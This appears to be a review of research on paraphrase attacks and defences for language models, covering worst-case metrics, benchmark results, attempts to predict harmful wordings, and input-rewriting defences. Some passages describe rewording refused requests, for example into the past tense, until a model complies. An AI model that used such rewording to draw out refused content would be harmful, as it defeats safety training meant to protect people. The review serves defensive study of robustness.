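# Defences against paraphrase attacks on language models: inference-time and training-time methods

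## What is a paraphrase attack, and what counts as a defence?

In a paraphrase attack, the attacker has several ways to word the same request and chooses one on which the language model fails. The model may answer a harmless question badly, or it may help with a harmful request that it refuses when worded plainly. A defence is any method that makes such failures rarer. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) use the term differently in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, to mean rewording machine-written text so that detectors no longer recognise it.

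*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example of a paraphrase changing a model's answer. The researchers asked Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, whether an email with the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam, using two wordings that few people would think asked for different things. When the request began "On the basis of the subject of the email", the model answered that the email was probably spam because the subject line read like a sensational claim. When it began "Examine the email topic", the model answered that the email was probably fine, saying that it addressed a specific person and had no spelling mistakes. A judge model estimated the chance of beating a reference answer from GPT-4 at 0.99 for the first answer and 0.0005 for the second.

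The defences act on different parts of the machinery, so a short account of it helps. The text that a user sends is the prompt. The model cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, write the computation for a prompt x as a chain of functions:

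f_L( … f₂( f₁( g(x) ) ) … )

Here g turns tokens into vectors and f₁ to f_L are the layers. The hidden states are the vectors that come out of each layer. Two prompts that express the same meaning in different words start out as different vectors, and nothing in the design forces the layers to bring them closer together. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples. When the examples pair inputs with the desired answers, it is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

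A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Usually the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process, called sampling, means the same prompt can get different answers on different occasions, which makes the effect of wording harder to measure. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments in a positive framing (how effective is it?) and a negative one (how ineffective is it?). The two answers pointed to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. When the positive question was asked twice in identical words, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. The four-point gap is statistically significant, but most of the disagreement occurred without any rewording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question,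 Different Answers*, avoid this problem by switching the randomness off.

### Average and worst case

Take a question q and a set of n wordings w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that share its meaning. Let s(w) be the score of the model's answer to wording w. The score might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it might be a win-rate, the judge model's estimate of the probability that the answer beats a reference model's answer. Then:

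average(q) = ( s(w₁) + s(w₂) + … + s(wₙ) ) / n

worst(q) = the smallest of s(w₁), s(w₂), …, s(wₙ)

A model's worst-case performance is the mean of worst(q) over all the questions in a test. Each question has its own minimum, so the lowest-scoring wording can differ between questions. With right-or-wrong scoring, worst(q) is 1 if the model answers correctly in every wording tried and 0 otherwise, so worst-case performance is the share of questions where worst(q) is 1.

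Nobody can test every wording of a question, so a measured worst case always somewhat overstates how well a model would do on its true worst wording. The measured figure falls as more wordings are tested. For Llama-2-70b-chat, Cao and colleagues found a worst-case win-rate of 13.95% with five wordings per question and 9.38% with eleven. Worst-case figures from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the experiments used the same number of wordings.

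A defence can raise a model's worst-case score while lowering its average. Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three wordings of a question, and a defence changes all three scores to 0.5. The worst case rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but the average falls from 0.63 to 0.5. Cao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with voting, which produces one answer from the model's predictions on several wordings of a question. Voting raised the worst-case win-rate of Llama-2-13b-chat from 4.83% to 17.26% but cut its average from 23.97% to 17.26%. The two figures are equal after voting because every wording receives the same answer. A method that only improves answers to wordings the model already handled well raises the average and leaves the minimum unchanged.

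Measuring only whether a model's answers agree across wordings requires no answer key, but a model can be consistently wrong or consistently useless. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Llama-3.1 8B got about 1% of the questions right, yet its grade varied with the wording on only 4%, mostly because it declined to answer. GPT-4.1 got 38% right, and its grade varied on 30%. Ranking the two by consistency would therefore put Llama-3.1 8B ahead of the much more accurate GPT-4.1. The same limit applies to the measure in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), which tests whether a model's answers about a statement and its opposite are consistent with each other and does not rank models by factual accuracy.

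Average accuracy can also stay the same while grades on individual questions change. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, both on the original wordings and by majority vote across paraphrases. But the majority grade differed from the original grade on 23% of the questions, with the gains and losses cancelling out.

### Ordinary users and attackers

In the more common setting, there is no attacker. People ask for things in their own words, and the model handles some wordings badly. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell medical exam cases in several voices, and a separate check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts. In one dementia case, the clinical version has "no hallucinations", where the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of eleven models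 chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version, but eight of eleven chose Lewy body dementia, for which visual hallucinations are a key symptom, when given the patient's version. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often added details, so they are not paraphrases in the strict sense. Still, the case shows why the worst wording matters even when no one has chosen it maliciously. A patient who speaks of spirits will probably do so at every visit, so good average performance across all patients does little to help that patient.

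In the other setting, someone wants a refused request fulfilled and rewords it until the model complies. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) describes one such attack, which turns a harmful request into a question about the past. The attack counts as a success if at least one of several attempts draws an unsafe reply, so it again measures the worst case. Let s(w) be 1 when the model refuses wording w and 0 when it complies. Then worst(q) is 0 if any wording gets through, and worst-case performance equals one minus the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under attack. The average over wordings is uninformative here because the attacker needs only one that works. The hardest attacker to defend against is an adaptive one, who knows the defence and searches for inputs that defeat it. A model that refused everything would score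 perfectly, so experiments in this setting also have to count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they look harmful.

Some research uses an attacker's method to study errors that ordinary users might encounter. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) presents a generator that searches for paraphrases of factual questions that a model gets wrong after answering the original correctly. Faghih and colleagues instead ask for natural variations, such as a more formal tone or a different order of clauses, without searching for ones that make the model fail. The two methods will find different worst cases for the same model, and a defence that handles natural variations may still fail on paraphrases found by search.

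### What is not a paraphrase

A paraphrase reads fluently. Cao and colleagues set aside earlier tests that deleted words or shuffled sentences, reasoning that a flawed prompt can be expected to get a worse answer. The same reasoning applies to typos. Gibberish suffixes, which an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a request, are even less like paraphrases. A filter can look for their strange strings of characters, which a fluent paraphrase does not contain.

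Fu and Barez distinguish rewording a query from changing the template around it, such as the field names and separators that frame the examples in a prompt. A developer can try many templates on a set of test questions and keep the best, but can't test a user's wording this way because the question arrives once and without a known answer.

A wrapped prompt adds text to a request, such as a role-play frame, to change how the model responds. The request itself may stay the same. A defence that learns to ignore the added text may not help when the request itself is reworded, because there is no added text to ignore.

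A different request on the same topic is easy to mistake for a paraphrase. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took requests for usable harmful content that models had refused and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests every time. This is not a failure of robustness, because the new requests ask for something else, and a defence that blocked them would be over-refusing.

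### "Same meaning" is a judgement

All these definitions depend on the idea of wordings that share a meaning, but *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) notes that no definition of paraphrase is universally accepted. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) contrast the exact equivalence used by logicians with the approximate equivalence used by linguists, and list 25 kinds of change that meet the looser standard. They had two annotators judge about ten sentence pairs of each kind. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym swaps but only 70% of tense changes, and their agreement with each other was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

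In the attack on refusals, the paraphrase may put a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people once did the harmful thing. The attacker counts an answer as a success because the information works just as well today, although one could argue that the model has answered a different question, since the literal question is about history.

Tone also makes it hard to define a paraphrase. Most people would accept an added "please" as part of one, but fewer would accept a death threat. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, added polite, rude and threatening openings to 570 exam questions without changing the questions, so the correct answers stayed the same. ChatGPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with no opening, 81.1% with a polite one and 71.2% after a threat, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 89.4% and 90.7% throughout.

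Bhagat and Hovy accept near-synonyms as paraphrases, such as "slim" and "skinny", or a bus that "seats" forty students and one that "crams in" forty. The difference doesn't matter for a question of fact, but when a user asks for advice about a "skinny" friend rather than a "slim" one, a slightly different answer may be better.

People disagree about what counts as a paraphrase, even when many annotators judge the same pair. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) collected judgements from 20 or 21 trained annotators on each pair in one of its sets of paired passages from news interviews, and reports that judgements vary most for paraphrases. Experiments on language models therefore use a set procedure to decide which rewordings count. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 write the rewordings and people check and correct each one. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write them and judge whether they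 matched the original, then used a second model to test whether each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the outcome on 92% to 98% of pairs.

Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a stricter second judge of the rewordings for a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often the majority result across wordings differed from the result on the original. For Llama-3 8B the rate fell only slightly, from 13.7% to 13.1%. For GPT-4.1-mini it halved, from 2.7% to 1.35%. They conclude that their findings hold under stricter checks, which seems right for the weaker models. For the strongest ones, a fair part of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from rewordings that changed the question. A deliberate search for failures probably makes this worse, since it will tend to select such rewordings. Careful rewording also does not always change a model's behaviour. In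 *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), judges accepted 262 of 285 machine rewrites of decision problems, and four models showed no reliable change in behaviour on them.

### Inference-time and training-time defences

Inference means running a trained model on a query. An inference-time defence runs on each query and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It may rewrite the input, combine the answers to several wordings, or have the model reason for longer before it answers. Anyone who can send the model a prompt can use most of these methods, including a company that rents the model from its developer. The voting method that Cao and colleagues tested is one exception, because it averages the model's next-token probabilities over all the wordings, and some hosted services don't reveal those probabilities. Inference-time defences add computation to every query.

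A training-time defence changes the weights before anyone uses the model. Developers can fine-tune on reworded examples. They can also use consistency training, which pushes the model towards the same output, or the same hidden states, on inputs that it should treat alike. A third option is adversarial training, which uses inputs or perturbations chosen to make the model fail. These methods require access to the weights, so only the developer or, for open models, people with suitable hardware can use them. Users notice no delay from training-time defences, and Fu and Barez say they work on training because inference-time methods add delay and require extra computation.

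Longer reasoning is a borderline case because developers train models to do it. It counts as an inference-time defence here because it requires extra computation for each answer. A company can also combine the two kinds of defence by putting a rewriting step in front of a model that its developer has already fine-tuned. An attacker who downloads an open model can leave out an inference-time defence, since it is part of the software around the model. A training-time defence is part of the weights, though more fine-tuning may undo it.

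## How far does rewording change what models do, and can bad wordings be predicted?

Much of the early evidence on worst-case performance comes from RobustAlpacaEval, a test that Cao and colleagues built in 2024. It contains 100 everyday requests, including the spam question about dermatologists, each with ten paraphrases. Turning one paraphrase into another takes word-level edits equal to about 72% of their length on average. A model answers all eleven wordings of each request, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers against its own, so a win-rate of 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

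| Model | Average win-rate (%) | Worst wording (%) | Best wording (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2b | 15.27 | 4.42 | 36.60 | 11.78 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 13.32 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 | 12.86 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 21.82 | 4.22 | 45.26 | 14.60 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 | 16.25 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 15.61 |
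| Gemma-1.1-7b | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 | 19.07 |

The standard deviation measures how much a model's scores vary across the eleven wordings of a request, averaged over requests. Llama-2-70b-chat roughly matches GPT-4 Turbo on its best wordings but loses to it nine times in ten on its worst. All seven models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the benchmark to test defences.

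### How much of the gap is chance?

Suppose a model answers one wording eleven times and the scores vary at random. The lowest score will fall well below the average even though the wording never changed. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the lowest of eleven lies about 1.586 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the highest lies the same distance above it. For Llama-2-70b-chat that gives:

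expected worst = 29.18 − 1.586 × 15.61 ≈ 4.4

expected best = 29.18 + 1.586 × 15.61 ≈ 53.9

The same calculation works for smaller numbers of wordings, and Cao and colleagues give measured figures to set beside it.

| Wordings per request | Worst, measured | Worst, expected | Best, measured | Best, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.2 | 29.18 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 20.4 | 37.34 | 38.0 |
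| 5 | 13.95 | 11.0 | 47.55 | 47.3 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 4.4 | 54.86 | 53.9 |

The best measured scores match the expected ones to within about a point. The worst are higher than expected, probably because a win-rate can't go below zero, which squeezes the low scores together. The 45-point gap between best and worst is therefore about what eleven draws with this spread would produce, and is not evidence for a special class of disastrous wordings.

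The calculation can't tell where the spread comes from. Part of it may come from the wording, and part from variation that would appear if the model answered the same wording again. If the two parts are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

variance of single answers = variance due to wording + variance between repeated answers

To separate the effect of wording from the variation between repeated answers, an experimenter needs several answers to each wording. Averaging r answers divides the variance between repeated answers by r and leaves the variance due to wording unchanged. Suppose repeated answers to one wording had a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard deviation due to wording would then be about 10 points, compared with the measured 15.61, and the expected score of the worst of eleven wordings would rise from 4.4 to about 13.

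Cao and colleagues report no such control. Their paper also gives no error bars and no sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. If sampling was off, the differences between answers come from the wording, but if it was on, some unknown share is due to chance. Even without sampling, a small change in wording can tip a close choice between two early tokens and change the rest of the answer. The resulting failure still affects the user who typed that wording, but the wording may have no feature that explains it.

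Other researchers have built the control into their methods. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes sampling from several wordings of each question and splitting a model's uncertainty into a part due to paraphrasing and a part due to sampling. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out a similar split between test items, prompt variants and repetitions. It requires the variants to keep the task, answer format and scoring fixed, because otherwise the effects of changing them would be counted as variance due to wording.

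How much of the variation is random depends heavily on what the experimenter scores. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For the quantity of output, the figures are 4% and 34%. A single answer per prompt would therefore be a reasonable guide to originality but a poor one to quantity. The clinical-trial experiment by Yun and colleagues, in which most of the disagreement appeared without any rewording, resembles the quantity result.

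### Current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on a benchmark of 136 families of four prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times. The tasks are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Prompts within a family differ in names, clause order or layout. The right answer may also differ, so the prompts are closely related but not strict paraphrases.

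The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% on a stricter measure, which counts a family of four prompts as solved only if the model answers every prompt correctly four times out of four. As with RobustAlpacaEval, some of that fall comes from requiring more correct answers. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would solve only 70% of families (0.978 to the power of 16). If it instead failed certain prompts every time and never failed the others, it would solve about 91% (0.978 to the power of 4). It solved 92.4%, so nearly all of its failures came from particular prompts, and asking again would not help. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts that it failed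 only sometimes.

These figures overstate how often a current model would fail an ordinary reworded question, because Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one model in an earlier panel had failed it. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and rewording the question would probably not have prevented many of those. On families without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure.

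Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested true paraphrases on six multiple-choice benchmarks and found mostly small effects. They used GPT-4o to write three kinds of paraphrase and recorded the drop in accuracy for whichever kind lowered it most. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 percentage points and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, lost 5.66. Typos, spacing errors and similar damage to words lowered the same models' accuracy by 6.49 and 9.32 points. One explanation they offer is that model-written paraphrases standardise the language, which makes the questions easier. If so, the problem extends beyond this benchmark, because most of these experiments use model-written rewordings, and people's own rewordings could be harder.

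Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in right-or-wrong scores was due to wording, which captures changes that cancel out in an average. A question adds nothing to this share if the model gets every variant right or every variant wrong, and adds the most if the model gets half of them right. For some models, the share was as high as half of the total variance. The researchers treat this figure as an upper bound because it includes typos and added text as well as paraphrases, and because each model answered each variant only once.

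Failures become much more common when someone searches for them. The generator in *Hallucination-R1* wrote five rewordings of each question, and the models answered with sampling switched off. At least one rewording made GPT-5 answer wrongly on 12% to 26% of the questions it had first got right, depending on the dataset and the generator's size. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the range was 71% to 87%.

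The small model's figure probably exaggerates the effect of wording. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 12% to 31% of the original questions correctly, and some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses, which are likely to fail when the question is reworded. The measure also leaves out questions that moved from wrong to right. Some rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning. On a sample from one dataset, human annotators accepted 83% of the generator's first paraphrases as equivalent, while the judge model accepted 87% across the full dataset.

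### Does the scoring exaggerate the problem?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in earlier experiments comes from the scoring. Many multiple-choice tests ignore the model's written answer and count the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Other tests search the answer for an exact string. A new template can lead a model to express the right answer in a form that these methods miss.

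To test this, the researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and compared the usual scoring with a judge model that decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9b's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the rule-based scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, accuracy was about as steady with that scorer as with the judge.

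This is strong evidence against older results that rely on option probabilities. It doesn't explain the results of RobustAlpacaEval or *Hallucination-R1*, which rely largely on judge models. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had also found that models were sensitive to prompts on open-ended tasks scored by judge models. Hua and colleagues varied the template around the question, such as whether letters or numbers label the options, but not the question's own wording. A model could be steady under only one of these kinds of change.

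Hua and colleagues' human check also shows more variation than their averages suggest. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but the answers to the other 27% were right under some templates and wrong under others, even with sampling switched off. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% kept the same verdict throughout. The average stayed steady despite these changes, as in the TruthfulQA result from Faghih and colleagues. The objection therefore holds against claims about average scores and model rankings, but answers to individual questions are still sensitive to wording, and worst-case performance depends on those answers.

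### Are larger models steadier?

Cao and colleagues concluded that scaling a model up does not make it more robust. The average win-rate rose by about ten points from Llama-2-7b-chat to Llama-2-70b-chat, but the standard deviation also rose, from 13.32 to 15.61. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) found mostly the opposite with newer models.

RoParQ takes multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and adds two paraphrases of each, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To stop the order of the options from affecting the result, Choi shuffled them into eight different orders. The benchmark keeps a question only if Llama-3.1-8B got it right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings, but not for all three. Its measure, XParaCon, starts with the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings of a question, averages this over questions and takes the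 negative logarithm to base 2:

XParaCon = −log₂(mean standard deviation)

Each extra point halves the spread. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.186 on general-knowledge questions, the 70B version 3.219 and the 405B version 3.272, which correspond to spreads of 0.220, 0.107 and 0.104.

The selection rule puts Llama-3.1-8B at a disadvantage because the set contains only questions on which it had been inconsistent. The pairs from other model families make a fairer test, but their spread depends partly on the average score, since scores near the middle of a scale have more room to vary than scores near either end. A right-or-wrong score with mean p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate roughly how much the spread would change if only the average score had changed.

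| Benchmark | Smaller and larger model | Average score | Spread | Change in spread | Change expected from score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustAlpacaEval | Llama-2 7B, 70B | 0.195, 0.292 | 0.133, 0.156 | +17% | +15% |
| RobustAlpacaEval | Gemma-1.1 2B, 7B | 0.153, 0.310 | 0.118, 0.191 | +62% | +29% |
| RoParQ, general knowledge | Llama-3.1 8B, 70B | 0.781, 0.869 | 0.220, 0.107 | −51% | −18% |
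| RoParQ, general knowledge | Mistral 7B, 24B | 0.697, 0.855 | 0.158, 0.115 | −27% | −23% |
| RoParQ, general knowledge | Qwen3 4B, 30B | 0.802, 0.866 | 0.139, 0.114 | −18% | −15% |

This reading resolves most of the conflict. Larger models score higher in both experiments, which moves them towards the middle of the scale on RobustAlpacaEval, where scores can spread, and towards the top on RoParQ, where they can't. Llama-3.1 improved by far more than the yardstick predicts, but its results are the ones the selection rule distorts. Gemma became less steady than the yardstick predicts, for no obvious reason.

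On RoParQ's mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B was steadier than Qwen3-30B (4.489 against 4.034) and slightly more accurate, so steadiness again went with accuracy and not with size. Kelly and colleagues found that reliability generally rose with a provider's larger models, though Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% on the strict measure and Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%. In Romanou and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 lost more accuracy to paraphrases than any of the six open models did. Size seems to help mainly by making more answers right. That still benefits users, because the worst case usually rises with the average. For example, Llama-2-70b-chat has the second-widest best-to-worst gap of the three Llama-2 chat models, after the 13B version, but the highest worst-case score.

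### Predicting the worst wording

If a test that takes little compute could identify bad wordings in advance, a system could reword only those. Cao and colleagues looked for such a test and found none that worked. They first checked whether different models do worst on the same wordings. All three Llama-2 models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models did for 13%. Chance alone would give about 1% and 9%.

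They then used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, to measure how closely the models agreed on the full ranking of the eleven wordings. W was 0.238 for all seven models, 0.443 for the three Llama models and 0.548 for the two Gemma models. These values show only slight agreement, even within a family, although the usual labels for them are weak, moderate and strong. The labels mislead because random rankings give an average W of 1 divided by the number of models, which is 0.14 for seven models, 0.33 for three and 0.5 for two. The average rank correlation between pairs of models, calculated from W, is 0.11 for all seven, 0.16 for the Llama models and 0.10 for the Gemma models.

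Measures that use the model itself did no better:

- Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. Earlier research had linked low perplexity to good performance, but within a request the correlation was positive about as often as it was negative.
- Min-K% probability averages the log-probabilities of a prompt's least likely tokens, and researchers use it to guess whether a text was in the training data. Its correlations with performance were weakly positive and not statistically significant.
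- A probe is a small network trained to read information from hidden states. When the researchers trained one to pick the better of two wordings, its accuracy stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing.
- The models could not choose for themselves either. Offered the best and worst wordings of a request, Llama-2-70b-chat picked the best 58.92% of the time, and the other three models tested scored between 49% and 51%.

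Cao and colleagues conclude that the worst wording is very hard to identify in advance. Chance could also explain at least part of this result. If luck helped decide which of eleven wordings, each answered once, scored lowest, no property of the wording could predict luck's effect, and two models with the same real weaknesses would still rank the wordings differently. Collecting several answers to each wording would show how much of the difficulty of predicting the worst one is due to noise.

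Kelly and colleagues used repeated answers and found more agreement between models on which prompts fail. In prompt families where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of the failed answers on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Variants in a family can have different correct answers, so some may be harder questions. The result therefore doesn't show that the same wordings of one question cause failures across models.

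Fu and Barez report the one positive finding about wordings themselves, using Llama-2-13b-chat on RobustAlpacaEval. They measured the straight-line distance between the hidden states of each original request and its worst paraphrase, taken at the last token in layer 20 of 40. Requests with a larger distance tended to show a larger drop in quality, as scored by a separate reward model (rank correlation 0.36). Fu and Barez based their training method on this observation.

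Distance from the original is a weak predictor. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in ranks, and with 100 requests the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.18 to 0.52. More importantly, the correlation compares different requests. It doesn't show that the most distant paraphrase of a given request is the worst one, which is the information a system would need before answering. Fu and Barez also report that the worst paraphrase is further from the original than paraphrases are from each other on average. The distance from the original to its other paraphrases would be a fairer baseline, because GPT-4 drafted all the paraphrases and they may resemble each other more than any of them resembles the original, however well the model answers them.

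Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical reason to expect some link. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model gives to the next token y. When the two states are close together, approximately:

| log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) | ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves, and the second is the distance between the states. Their product is an upper bound on the change in output. Even when the distance is large, the change can be small, because moving the hidden state in some directions hardly affects the answer. This may be why distance predicts so little.

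In tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters, Liu and Chu found that the distance grew from layer to layer. In Llama-3.2-3B it rose from near zero to about 70, which may be too far for the approximation to hold. When they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to the prompt, so the distance seems to cause some of the sensitivity. However, their main comparisons used different templates rather than rewordings of the question.

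*Hallucination-R1* reports similar limits for simple features of the text. Rewordings that caused errors overlapped heavily with those that didn't in word count and grammatical complexity. The two groups separated better when the researchers joined each question to its answer and measured the distance between the original pair and the reworded pair. This measure needs the model's answers to both wordings, so it can flag a suspicious answer but can't be used to choose a wording beforehand.

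## Does rewriting the input before answering help?

No known test identifies bad wordings in advance, so a system could rewrite every query and have the main model answer the rewritten version. Either the main model or a separate language model can do the rewriting.

A simple case shows what to expect. Suppose a neutral rewriter turns any wording of a question into a random wording with the same meaning, whichever wording it received. Every user can then expect the same score:

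expected score = average of s(w) over the wordings that the rewriter produces

Replacing each input with another random wording helps users who happened on the worst wording, hurts those who happened on the best, and leaves average performance roughly unchanged. Measured worst-case performance may not improve either, because rewriting eleven wordings separately produces eleven new random wordings, one of which will again score lowest. To do better, a rewriter has to favour wordings that suit the main model, or turn all wordings of a question into the same one.

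### Rewriting to the model's own taste

In self-refinement, the model rewrites the prompt in the wording it prefers and then answers its own version. When Cao and colleagues tried this on RobustAlpacaEval, the average win-rates of the three Llama-2 chat models fell by 10 to 14 points. Those models were mostly near chance at picking their better wording, which explains why rewriting didn't help. But choosing wordings at random would have left the average unchanged, so the rewrites must have been worse than ordinary paraphrases. Cao and colleagues offer only the general explanation that rewriting without test data to guide it can degrade a model's behaviour.

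Lost content is a likely cause. A rewrite can drop a length limit or a detail the answer depends on, and the main model never sees the original. A rewriter may also answer the query instead of rewriting it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase harmless instructions for other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally returned an answer instead, and Vicuna, an open chat model, then thanked the user for the information.

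Free rewriting has also produced large gains. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question and then answer it, all in one response. Average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 65% to 90%. Some of the questions were ambiguous to the model. When asked whether a famous person was born in an "even month", for example, GPT-4 sometimes took the phrase to mean a month with an even number of days. Rephrasing raised accuracy on these questions from 58% to 84%, but by only about one point on a common-sense test whose questions were already clear.

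When told to expand the question, GPT-4 may add information, and writing anything before answering gives it room to work on the problem. That is probably why its accuracy at joining the last letters of four names rose from 21% to 87%, so these gains don't show that it can find better paraphrases. Accuracy on the four-name task also varied from 75% to 87% across five wordings of the instruction to rephrase. Weaker models gained less, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna got slightly worse on questions about sport.

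Deng and colleagues also tested a two-step version, in which one model rewrites the question and a second model receives both the original and the rewrite. This lets a stronger model rewrite for a weaker one, and any detail missing from the rewrite is still in the prompt. However, the prompt also still contains whatever wording caused the problem, so this version would be a poor choice against an attacker.

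### Rewriters that learn from results

One approach is to train the rewriter by trial and error. The rewriter proposes wordings, the unchanged main model runs on each, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, describe several such systems for robots, including VLA Grounder, which learns to translate users' instructions into commands and is rewarded when the robot succeeds. They object that these systems need trials on each task and that what they learn doesn't carry over to new tasks. They propose written rules instead.

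Watts and Cui tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. One model, π0.5, turned on a simulated stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". "Fire up the stove" also worked every time, but "turn on the stove" worked in only 6% of trials. For another model, π0, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points. With at least 50 trials per phrase, differences this large are not due to chance. They also discarded cases where the less successful phrase could have referred to more than one object in the scene.

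Their method has three stages:

- **Gathering evidence.** A model writes many phrasings of eight simulated tasks, and π0 attempts each phrasing 36 times. About 200 further tasks have recordings of expert demonstrations but no simulator. For these, the researchers measure how far π0's predicted gripper movements depart from the expert's, a rough substitute whose correlation with actual success is 0.54.
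- **Writing the rules.** A large language model reads the scored phrasings and condenses them into 10 to 20 rules. One rule keeps "plate" and forbids "dish", and another changes "onto" to "on".
- **Applying the rules.** Before the robot moves, one model writes notes on the instruction and the scene, and another uses the notes and the rules to rewrite the instruction. The two calls take roughly 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model, and happen once per task.

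Watts and Cui tested the rules on twelve tasks that they had not used as evidence for them. Some instructions were deliberately convoluted, some came from a model asked to write naturally, and some came from 37 people aged 11 to 85 who had watched a video of each task. The table compares rewriting by the rules with free rewriting, averaged over the same three models. The figures for the rules, and the one for free rewriting of people's instructions, are calculated from the relative gains reported in the paper.

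| Instructions | No rewriting (% success) | Free rewriting (% success) | Rewriting under rules (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted | 24.5 | 24.3 | about 31 |
| Written by people | 23.0 | about 26 | about 28 |
| Written naturally by a model | 26.0 | 28.8 | about 31 |
| The benchmark's own | 36.1 | 30.5 | – |

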